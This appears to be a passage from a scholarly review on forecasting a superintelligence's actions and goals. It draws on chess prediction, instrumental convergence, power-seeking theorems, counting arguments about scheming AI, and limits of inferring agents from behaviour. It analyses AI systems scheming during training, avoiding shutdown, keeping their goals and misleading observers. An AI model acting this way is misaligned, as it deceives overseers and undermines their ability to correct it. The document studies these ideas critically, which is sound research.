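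In a simpler case, two opponents can have the same move probabilities but different chances of winning. Suppose the opponent must choose between moves A and B. One wins and the other loses, but you can't work out which, so you think each is 50% likely to be the winning move. You expect Kasparov to see the answer, so you think he is 50% likely to play A but almost certain to win. You think the computer is also 50% likely to play A, but only 50% likely to win, because its choice doesn't depend on which move is better. If a game contained ten such choices, the computer would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right.

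Someone who can work out that move A wins would be almost certain that Kasparov will play it. Only a forecaster who cannot do that analysis would see the two opponents as alike, move by move.

### Uncertainty about logical facts

The rules of chess determine whether A or B wins, so you could settle the question by thinking alone. Philosophers call a reasoner who knows every consequence of what they know "logically omniscient". *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between logical and empirical uncertainty with a computer whose program you know. Your uncertainty about its output is empirical if the input depends on a coin toss that you did not see, because you would need to observe the result. It is logical if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and you have not done the calculation, which requires no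 observation.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a digit of π. If one statement logically implies another, the implied statement must be at least as probable. 1 + 1 = 2 counts as implying every other mathematical truth, so anyone certain of it would have to be certain of every digit of π and of the best move in every chess position.

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard, called logical induction, for reasoners who fall short of this. They treat probabilities as market prices for bets on statements, much as the betting analysis of credence does. Roughly, a reasoner meets the standard if no trader who uses a reasonably fast program and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from these prices over time. The classic betting argument for the axioms of probability rules out any set of bets that guarantees a loss, however hard to find, while logical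 induction only requires protection against traders who could find such bets efficiently.

They proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. If there is no fast way to guess the distant digits of π, the algorithm learns to give a probability of about 10% to each one being a 7. It also learns many patterns among mathematical statements long before it can prove the statements.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks it irrational to be 50% confident of a mathematical fact, and it helps make sense of the weak player's beliefs. It is much less useful for forecasting. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and its good properties appear only in the long run, which may be very long. Someone could hold almost any opinion about the first superintelligence and still reason well in the long run.

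### Forecasting results from results

Chess players forecast results without calculating anything about the moves. The Elo system gives each player a rating that depends only on the results of their games and the ratings of their opponents. In its usual modern form, a player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. Equal players have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The expected score is not quite the probability of winning, because a player could score 0.91 per game with 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or with 82 wins and 18 draws.

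*Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2015) describes the range of human chess skill in steps of 200 rating points. Eleven steps separate a typical adult beginner, rated 600, from a champion rated 2800. Chess programs on desktop computers had already reached 3200. Someone who did not know how the pieces move could use these ratings to forecast the winner of a game, so forecasting a result does not require a theory of how the stronger player will win.

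But the forecaster does need past results against the right kind of opponents. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a chess-playing neural network that was rated 2895 against humans on the website Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest several possible reasons, including that most humans on the site rarely play programs, so the two ratings may not be comparable. The ratings differ by nearly 600 points even in a single game with fixed rules. Nobody has a record of contests between superintelligences and human civilisation from which to calculate a rating.

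### How well people and programs predict moves

Regan also forecasts individual moves, which he likens to setting a bookmaker's odds rather than looking into a crystal ball. He judges the odds by how well they even out over hundreds of moves. Neural networks trained on very large numbers of online games now forecast human moves most accurately. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested their model Maia-3 on 884,049 positions from fast games. In 57.1% of them, the model's first choice was the move the human played. The test left out opening moves, which are easy to memorise, and positions after a player had begun to run short of time. The model in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) also takes the clock into account. On a different set of positions, it did 1.34 percentage points better than Maia-3 overall, and almost five points better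 when players were desperately short of time.

A forecast can be informative even when its first choice is wrong. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reported an average perplexity of 4.07 for an earlier model. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty, so the model's forecasts left about 2 bits of uncertainty, compared with 5.2 bits for 37 equally likely moves.

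Yampolskiy proposes a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the forecaster and the agent. If so, stronger players should be harder for a given model to predict. The results in *Matilda* (2026) do not fit this. The largest version of Maia-3 predicted 52.1% of the moves of players rated 900 to 1200, 61.2% for those rated 2500 to 2800, and 58.0% for those above 2800. This is probably because weak players go wrong in many different ways, while strong players more often agree on the best move. Tang and colleagues found that at its strongest setting Stockfish, a program that looks for the best move, matched 44.6% of masters' moves but only 36.9% of the moves of the least skilled group. However, these models had many games by strong humans to learn from, and Stockfish is much stronger than any human. A forecaster of the first superintelligence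 would have no record of similar agents to learn from and no program more capable than the agent.

The best players remain hard to predict even with the games and the computing power. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) tested Maia-2 on the games of 16 leading players of the 20th century. Maia-2 predicted 45.2% of Kasparov's moves, and adjusting it to his style with his other games raised this only to 45.3%.

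Ruoss and colleagues tried to predict Stockfish, a chess engine that plays better than any human. They trained networks to estimate how Stockfish would evaluate each legal move, and a small network picked Stockfish's preferred move 63% of the time. Their largest network played at grandmaster level against humans without searching ahead. As Vinge's principle would suggest, it had learned to play well by learning to predict a strong player. But it was still weaker than Stockfish, and they could not get it to imitate Stockfish perfectly.

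People can improve at this too. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for concepts that seemed to be present in its games but not in human ones, then chose positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to find the best move in some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same positions, and then tried a new set. Together they chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before studying its calculations and 24 of 51 afterwards, an increase from 25% to 47%. One grandmaster went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

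In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero preferred to attack with the bishop first, provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreat to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing the calculations. Someone who trusted AlphaZero would have guessed from the seemingly wasted bishop move that White's position was better than it looked, without knowing why.

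Schut and colleagues picked unusual positions, so their results do not show how often grandmasters could predict AlphaZero's ordinary moves. They call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants, and they acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from a general readiness to look for strange moves. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), adds that after the lesson the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, so they had thought of the move and misjudged it. A chess forecaster can consider every legal move and never needs to assign a probability to "something else". Forecasters of a superintelligence could misjudge the options on their list and also leave out the one it takes.

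### Thermostats and pinball machines

Some readers of Yudkowsky's argument doubt that predicting a result without the steps that lead to it is remarkable, because we can do the same with things that nobody considers intelligent. A thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room at about 20°C, although nobody can say when the heating will come on without knowing the weather and how many people will be in the room. Gravity will bring a pinball to the hole at the bottom of the machine, whichever bumpers it hits on the way.

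The thermostat comparison makes the argument less mysterious without weakening it. Any system that detects how far it is from a target and acts to close the gap can produce a steady result through varying actions. Forecasting the result requires knowing the target and whether the system is powerful enough to reach it, since even a perfect thermostat cannot keep a room warm if the heater is too small. The actions are hard to predict for different reasons, however. Someone with full information about the weather and the room could easily work out when the heating will come on, whereas a weak chess player has full information about the board and still cannot predict Kasparov's moves.

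The pinball is less like Kasparov. Anyone who knew the chance of each bounce at each bumper could calculate from those chances alone that the ball will reach the hole. This does not work for Kasparov, as the randomised player shows, because the forecaster also has to know that he is trying to win. A small ridge in front of the hole would stop the ball, but your friend will take another road if roadworks block the way to the airport. A forecast that relies on an agent's goal can therefore stay correct despite changes that the forecaster did not foresee, which is a large advantage when the agent is a superintelligence.

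Unpredictable moves are not necessarily a sign of skill. An opponent who chooses among the legal moves with equal probability is harder to predict than Kasparov, but any competent player can be confident of beating them.

### From the board to the world

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the argument to superintelligence in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that they could not predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17 but could easily predict that it would beat them. They say the same of AIs that steer the real world. The smarter these AIs are, the harder it is to predict exactly what they will do, and the easier it is to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

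Chess supports this claim under favourable conditions. Its rules define wins, draws and losses, so nobody has to argue about how to divide up the possible results. They also fix the legal moves. An agent limited only by physical law has no such list of moves, which should make a forecaster more confident that it will find some way to do anything that can be done. But the forecaster may not know what can be done. A superintelligence cannot achieve a result that physics rules out, just as Kasparov cannot win from a hopeless position, however well he plays.

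Intelligence also does not guarantee success against equals. The Elo formula gives two players with the same rating an expected score of 0.5 each, whether they are beginners or far beyond any human. If several superintelligences wanted incompatible things, no one could predict from their intelligence alone which of them would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is most convincing for a single agent with no serious rivals.

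People would care a great deal about how a superintelligence achieved its goal, whereas someone betting on a chess match doesn't care which moves the winner makes. Yampolskiy argues that most paths to any desirable state of the world are themselves unsafe or undesirable. For example, someone could confidently predict that an agent will end a famine without knowing what else it will do along the way.

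The largest difference is that nobody has fixed the agent's goal. The probability of an outcome O is

P(O) = Σ P(G) × P(O | G),

where the sum runs over every goal G the agent might have. In a championship match, almost all the probability belongs to the goal of winning. Suppose someone thinks a superintelligence is 70% likely to want to dismantle the Earth, and 30% likely to want to leave it alone. If it would succeed in dismantling the Earth 60% of the time that it wanted to, the Earth has a 42% chance of being dismantled. If it were so capable that it always succeeded, the figure would rise to 70%, and making it even smarter would change nothing. So greater intelligence makes the outcome easier to predict only up to a point, and beyond that the forecast can be no better than the forecaster's knowledge of the goal.

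Predicting that a superintelligence will get what it wants rules out almost nothing if we have no independent information about its goal. Whether the Earth survived or disappeared, one could say that the agent wanted that outcome. The prediction that Kasparov will win is different, because a loss would refute it.

When the goal is uncertain, a surprising act may also be evidence about the goal. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a surprising move by a smarter chess player points to a fact about the consequences of the rules that the observer did not know. That inference is reasonable if everyone knows that the player wants to win. But suppose your friend is driving you to the airport, as far as you know, and passes the turning for it. There may be a quicker route, or you may not be going to the airport. If you were 95% sure of the destination, and think your friend would pass the turning 5% of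 the time when going to the airport and 50% of the time when going elsewhere, you should now be only about 66% sure. Although a strange move by Kasparov should make his opponent more confident that Kasparov will win, a strange act by a superintelligence could make people less confident that they know what it is trying to do, and it might even have reasons to mislead them.

In a 1998 comment, which Yampolskiy quotes in part, Bostrom was optimistic about narrowing down a superintelligence's possible goals. He suggested that people could list a fairly small number of plausible values, those that the most influential people might hold when the first superintelligence is created. Each would define an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much as possible of what that value favours, and the world would probably settle into one of them. A forecaster could then replace an unmanageable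 list of actions with a short list of outcomes. But this assumes that the superintelligence will have the values of the people who create it, and the forecaster would still need grounds for thinking one set of values more likely than another.

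## Where probabilities over its goals could come from

In the previous section's formula, P(O) = Σ P(G) × P(O | G), the forecast of an outcome depends on P(G), the probability of each goal the agent might have. Suppose the agent wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible, to look after people, or to finish one small task and then stop. Three forecasters agree that the chance it will dismantle the Earth within a century is 90% if it wants digits, 1% if it wants to look after people and 5% if it has the small task. They disagree only about how likely each goal is.

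| Forecaster | Digits of π | Looking after people | One small task | Earth dismantled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 32% |
| Ben | 10% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Cat | 80% | 10% | 10% | 73% |

Learning more about what the agent can do would not settle this disagreement. The forecasters could look for evidence about its goals or try to show that the goals hardly matter. P(O) always lies between the smallest and largest values of P(O | G). If every goal made dismantling the Earth between 85% and 95% likely, all three forecasters would have to answer in that range.

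### The values of the builders

For his short list of plausible values, described in the previous section, Bostrom used the values of influential people as evidence about a superintelligence's goals. He called the idea the "track hypothesis", because once events got onto the track for one value, they would follow it to the end.

The builders' values are a sensible place to look for probabilities over a superintelligence's goals, because people can study the builders before the machine exists. Bostrom thought the machine would end up with its builders' values unless somebody made a serious mistake. He found a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches implausible only because it was hard to imagine why anybody would build one.

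That exception assumes that builders choose the goal. But developers now train AI systems by rewarding good results, and a system can learn to pursue something that only accompanied those results. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simple agent learned to open chests with keys. It came to pursue keys for their own sake, which nobody had intended, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

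Knowing what a superintelligence values may not be enough to predict the end state. Bostrom pointed out that it might be hard to work out what the universe would have to look like to contain as much pleasure as possible. A forecaster who was certain of that goal would then still be unsure of P(O | G).

### Means that suit many ends

Bostrom later argued for what he called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If it is true, learning that an agent is superintelligent gives a forecaster no information about what it wants. The remaining hope for predicting its actions is that they depend little on its goals.

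The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, that agents with very different goals would want some of the same things as means to those goals. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent has a reason to survive because it is more likely to achieve its goals if it continues to exist. It also has a reason to keep its present goals, because an agent with new goals would stop working towards the old ones. Bostrom also lists better thinking, better technology and more resources.

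His forecast that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light fits the same pattern. Making as much pleasure as possible and making as many park benches as possible both take matter and energy, and most matter is far away. The forecast is plausible for any goal that always favours more of something physical. An agent that wants to finish one small task has no obvious reason to leave the planet, so the forecaster still has to estimate how likely each kind of goal is.

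An agent may not do something even if it would help the agent achieve its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, if a superintelligence wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop advanced technology would delay the milk.

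Some people reply that a superintelligence might as well acquire money or technology, since doing so would have so little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small already assumes something about its desires. This answer is only partly convincing. A more capable agent needs less time and energy to get most things, whatever it wants, although it might object to the methods for other reasons.

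Thorstad adds that forecasts of disaster depend on how much power the agent pursues. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point in the journal *Philosophy of AI* about countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor. It is therefore safer to forecast that an agent will acquire resources than that it will take everything, but the safer forecast is so broad that putting up a solar panel would fulfil it.

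Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a further gap. Bostrom's argument is about means that promote an agent's goals, but it doesn't explain what promoting a goal is.

### Shuffling the rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove a version of the thesis. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal agent chooses its moves to collect as much reward as possible over time. They define the power of a state s as

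POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent receives whatever it does next. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

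These figures depend on how the rewards are distributed. To avoid choosing a distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and count the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, and the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign them. Being switched off has the reward of 4 in six of these, and in the other 18 an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid being switched off.

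Beyond this example, the theorem covers every reward function in environments with a certain symmetry, where, roughly, one course of action leads to a copy of all the options that another offers, and perhaps to more. In a small environment like this one, Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the shuffled versions of any reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised that minimum to three-quarters. It also suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

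Turning these fractions into probabilities requires an assumption about how likely each shuffled version is. Treating 18 cases in 24 as a 75% chance, for example, assumes that all 24 are equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. If designers succeeded 99% of the time in making an agent content to be switched off, the probability that it would accept shutdown would be at least 99%, and the theorem would still be true. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents gather resources at the expense of others.

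Thorstad shows that the probabilities depend heavily on which states are listed. Suppose we replace the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave once it enters, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 12 states and the world outside has three, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 12 cases out of 15. The reasoning used to predict resistance to shutdown now gives an 80% probability that the agent will enter Dreamland.

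A natural reply is that an intelligent agent would see all the dream states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but it relies on reasoning about what the agent is likely to value instead of on counting states. The principle of indifference has the same problem, because choosing how to list the possibilities also takes a judgment beyond counting them.

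He also doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of versions of him that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. This is a good objection to treating the fractions as probabilities, but it is less reassuring about AI. His confidence in his own values rests on knowing how people grow up, and it is an open question whether training shapes a superintelligence as reliably.

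### Desires drawn at random

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are random, and works out what such an agent, whom he calls Sia, would do. Sia's desires assign a number to every complete way the world could be. The forecaster expects the same number on average for every world, considers a number above that average as likely as one the same distance below it, and learns nothing about one world's number from another's.

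Under these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer any act A to any act B as the reverse. If her only options were to destroy humanity or leave it alone, the chance of each would be 50%.

With three or more options, some can be likelier than others. Gallow shows this by adding the assumption that each world's number comes from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Sia values an act by averaging the numbers of the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging many random numbers rarely gives an extreme result, and the best option is usually extreme. The spread of the forecaster's guesses about how much she values act A is proportional to

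√Σ P<sub>A</sub>(W)²,

where P<sub>A</sub>(W) is the probability that A leads to world W. This is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for an even chance of two worlds and 0.5 for an even chance of four. Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance. In Gallow's example, three acts that differ in this way have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

He also proves that each of n options has a probability of at least 1/2<sup>n−1</sup>. With three options the minimum is 25%, so none of them can exceed 50%. With 20 options the minimum is about one in 500,000, and an agent limited only by physics has far more than 20, so the guarantee is useless for such an agent.

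When decisions come in sequence, Sia is also biased towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and choose one of four later prizes. If the forecaster has no reason to think she prefers any one of the five, today's prize has a 1 in 5 chance of being her favorite, so there is an 80% chance that she waits. This resembles the theorem about optimal policies, but Gallow shows that wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. For example, Sia might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she lives. If she settles on a complete plan at the start, she will probably play, because most of the available plans begin that way.

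Gallow finds support for only one goal on Bostrom's list, keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will choose between two prizes, and changing her desires would guarantee that she picks the first, while keeping them would leave both open. She keeps her desires in two of the three possible outcomes, so if the forecaster treats the three alike, the probability that she keeps them is two-thirds. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, disputes even this goal, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

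Gallow and Turner's group both shuffle an agent's values but reach different conclusions, mainly because they attach those values to different things. Turner's group assigns rewards to states, regardless of how the agent reached them, while Gallow assigns values to whole worlds, which include the agent's own choices. Gallow does not want to rule out in advance that an agent calculating π might dislike stopping to gather materials.

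Gallow assumes that how much an agent values one world is independent of how much it values any other, which is hard to believe. Someone who learns that an agent loves a world with a trillion paperclips should expect it to love a world with a trillion and one. If most goals concern a few physical features of the world, more control over the world will usually help, and instrumental convergence becomes more plausible. On the forum LessWrong, a critic argued that most randomly chosen agents would gain power early and use it later. Gallow answered that he was "not at all confident" about what randomly sampled desires would lead to in the case they were discussing.

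Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Similarly, a bias towards an act may make it more likely and still leave its probability close to zero.

### Counting the goals that training could produce

Training shapes an AI's goals, so other arguments start there. Many goals would lead a system to behave well during testing, and few of these are the goals its developers want. According to the counting argument, training will therefore probably produce a goal they don't want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a version about "scheming", in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. He gave more weight to a "hazy" form of the argument, in which the claim is only that scheming deserves substantial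 probability because there seem to be many ways for it to arise.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies with a parody. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 examples of adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999<sup>99,999,008</sup> functions agree with all the examples, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. By the logic of the counting argument, the network should have learned one of these, but networks trained on this task do learn to solve problems they have not seen.

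Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent the useless functions. Researchers rewarded failure on a separate set of problems, which produced networks that were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoided these bad solutions, even though they were close by.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody shows that the number of possible goals does not determine how likely training is to find them. But refuting an argument for scheming leaves the probability of scheming open, so the parody does not support a figure as low as 0.1%. For that they rely on further claims. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response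 to a subtle cue.

The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that the parody should have counted settings of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to change its behaviour. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting them predicts that networks will learn addition. Byrnes thinks it still predicts unwanted goals. An agent capable of scheming would give the right answers in training whatever it wanted, and those answers would therefore not be evidence for one goal over another.

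Another participant pointed to a video-game agent that had trained with a coin always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to run right and ignored the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although countless strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes. This is good evidence that training can pick out the intended goal from a vast number of alternatives. But an agent that simple could not have schemed, so the result does not answer Byrnes. Much of the disagreement is about whether a system understands its training well enough to give the right answers for reasons of its own.

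*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares choosing a goal at random with another of Bertrand's paradoxes, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle exceeds a certain length depends on how the chord is chosen. It also argues that hardly any of the possible genomes that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly.

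A commenter objected that friendly goals are rare on almost any sensible way of describing the possibilities. The reply was that this objection is itself a counting argument, since it counts ways of describing the possibilities. By the end their views were fairly close, since both thought counting provides some evidence. In the commenter's made-up figures, a random superintelligent network has almost no chance of being friendly, one built on a system already trained on large amounts of data has about a 20% chance, and one given further training after that has perhaps a 50% chance. On such figures, nearly all the probability of friendliness comes from facts about training.

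People disagree about what those facts are. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares support their forecast of alien preferences with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but notes that even a system that slightly overvalued green tea would count as misaligned. A catastrophe requires much larger errors, and he thinks these become less likely as systems understand people better. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but a scheming model could do that too.

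### What anyone knows about the designer

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments to the creationist argument that no working protein could have arisen by chance, because very few of the possible forms of a protein would work. The comparison is fair where a counting argument assumes that training is a random draw, since neither training nor natural selection is one.

The philosopher Elliott Sober criticised a different part of the creationist case. Defenders of design say that the vertebrate eye would be likely if an intelligent designer had made it and very unlikely otherwise. Sober objected that nobody can say how likely the eye is given a designer without knowing what the designer wanted and could do. A designer who preferred blind animals would not have made eyes. Defenders of design also cannot infer from the eye that the designer wanted eyes and then count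 the eye as a successful prediction. Their evidence about the designer's aims and abilities has to be independent of the eye. People have such independent evidence when they judge that a watch was designed, because they know about watchmakers. Sober's objection also applies to critics of design who say that no good designer would have given the panda such a clumsy thumb.

The creationist has no values for P(G) in the formula at the start of this section. Someone forecasting a superintelligence limited only by physical law has only part of what Sober asks for, because the description of the agent includes a good deal about its abilities but nothing about its aims.

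The track hypothesis meets Sober's demand in principle, because the builders' values are independent evidence about the machine's to the extent that researchers can show that training passes them on. Counting arguments can also meet it when they weight each possible goal by how readily training produces it, because researchers can measure that in existing systems. Shuffled rewards and random desires do not meet it, since nobody has observed a process that assigns goals this way. They show what would follow from complete ignorance of the agent's aims. Gallow himself concludes that people need more careful empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have.

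The argument from instrumental convergence still partly holds. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* imagines people finding a giant alien machine. They might recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity, and so infer that the machine was designed, without knowing what the electricity was for. They can use physics as independent evidence because it is the same for every designer. But this inference depends on having found the machine. Before that, they could have said only that aliens whose goals needed a lot of electricity would probably build something to carry it, without any idea how many aliens had such goals.

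A forecaster of superintelligence, unlike a creationist, can watch people build AI systems, vary the training and see which goals seem to result. But all the systems studied so far are weaker than a superintelligence, and if Byrnes is right, the better a system understands its training, the less its good behaviour reveals about its goals.

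## What past behaviour rules out in new situations

Suppose people have watched an agent for years, and know what it did in each situation and how well things turned out. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much they can infer from this record about what the agent will do in a situation it has never faced. The paper focuses on which actions the record rules out, rather than giving each action a probability.

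Their agent has a world model, which they represent as a set of equations that give each variable's value in terms of other variables and hidden factors. To predict what would happen if something outside the system fixed a variable, one replaces that variable's equation with the fixed value. The agent uses its model to estimate the average utility of each decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes the decision with the highest estimate. The agent need not contain such equations, as long as it behaves as if it did.

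The observer cannot see the model, but assumes that the agent is "grounded" in the environment where people have watched it. This means that its beliefs about the effects of every decision there are correct. In symbols,

P̂<sub>d</sub>(V) = P<sub>d</sub>(V) for every decision d,

where V stands for all the variables, P<sub>d</sub> for their actual probabilities when the agent takes decision d, and P̂<sub>d</sub> for the probabilities in the agent's model.

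Many models can give the same predictions in a familiar environment and different ones in a new one. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if at least one decision would be a mistake under every model that fits the agent's past behaviour, so an observer can rule that decision out. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

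### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues imagine an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a hospital's patients. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, and 40% of patients are at level 1. All of the patients at level 1 recover on B, and half recover on A. A third of the other patients recover whichever treatment they get. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

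The record does not show how the other 60% of patients would respond at level 1, and they may differ from the rest in general health or habits. Treatment B therefore may not be the better choice, even though it looks like the obvious one. Two models fit the record perfectly but predict different cure rates. In one, B would cure 80% of patients taking it and A would cure 20%. In the other, B would cure 40% and A would cure 80%. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned, and so cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

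Their first theorem shows when a record is good enough. Let z be the condition that something now imposes, such as the fixed blood pressure, and let c be whatever else the agent knows when it decides. For any decision a, the lowest average utility the agent could expect is

Low(a) = E<sub>a</sub>[Y | c, z] × P<sub>a</sub>(c, z) / (P<sub>a</sub>(c, z) + 1 − P<sub>a</sub>(z)),

where E<sub>a</sub>[Y | c, z] is the average utility in past cases where the agent took decision a and both c and z held. The highest average utility it could expect from another decision b is

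High(b) = (E<sub>b</sub>[Y | c, z] × P<sub>b</sub>(c, z) + 1 − P<sub>b</sub>(z)) / (P<sub>b</sub>(c, z) + 1 − P<sub>b</sub>(z)).

The observer can exclude b if and only if Low(a) − High(b) is positive for some decision a. This difference is a lower bound on how strongly the agent prefers a to b. For the medical AI, the bound is −0.4 for preferring B to A and −0.8 for preferring A to B. Both are negative, so the observer can exclude neither treatment. The record still tightens both bounds, which would be −1 without it.

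### How common the condition must have been

The formula is easier to follow when the agent has no other information, because both denominators are then 1. Suppose a delivery robot can take a tunnel or a bridge, and the city is about to switch off the streetlights permanently. In the past, the lights were off on a share q of the robot's trips by each route. On those trips, the tunnel gave an average utility of 0.9 and the bridge 0.2.

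The observer does not know what the robot thinks would have happened on its other trips if the lights had been off. Perhaps the lights were off only on quiet nights. In the worst case for the tunnel, the robot believes all its other tunnel trips would have had a utility of 0, so its estimate for the tunnel is 0.9q. In the best case for the bridge, it believes all its other bridge trips would have had a utility of 1, so its estimate for the bridge is 0.2q + (1 − q). The tunnel's estimate minus the bridge's is 1.7q − 1, so the observer can exclude the bridge only if q is more than 1/1.7, or about 59%.

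| Past trips with the lights off | Lowest estimate for the tunnel | Highest estimate for the bridge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 59% | 0.53 | 0.53 | about 0 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.68 | −0.32 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.92 | −0.83 |
| almost none | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Meeting this standard would require the lights to have been off on more than half of the trips, even if the tunnel had always given a utility of 1 in the dark and the bridge had always given 0. Watching more trips of the same kind would not help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

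A completely new option is even harder to rule out. If the city opens a ferry, the observer has no record of ferry trips, and the robot's expected utility for the ferry could be anything from 0 to 1. The record may show that the robot will prefer the tunnel to the bridge, but it cannot rule out the ferry unless a familiar route already gives the highest possible utility. Most of the options of a superintelligence limited only by physical law would be like the ferry, because nobody has seen any agent take them. The superintelligence's past behaviour would therefore rule out almost none of these options, although physics rules out some.

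### What else the observer might know

The theorem also assumes that the observer knows exactly what has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns of a change to some variables, but the observer knows only which variables changed, the bound is −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the record contains. Partial knowledge helps a little. For example, if the medical AI moves to a hospital with older patients, and everyone knows that 90% of them are at level 1, the bounds are −0.55 and −1.

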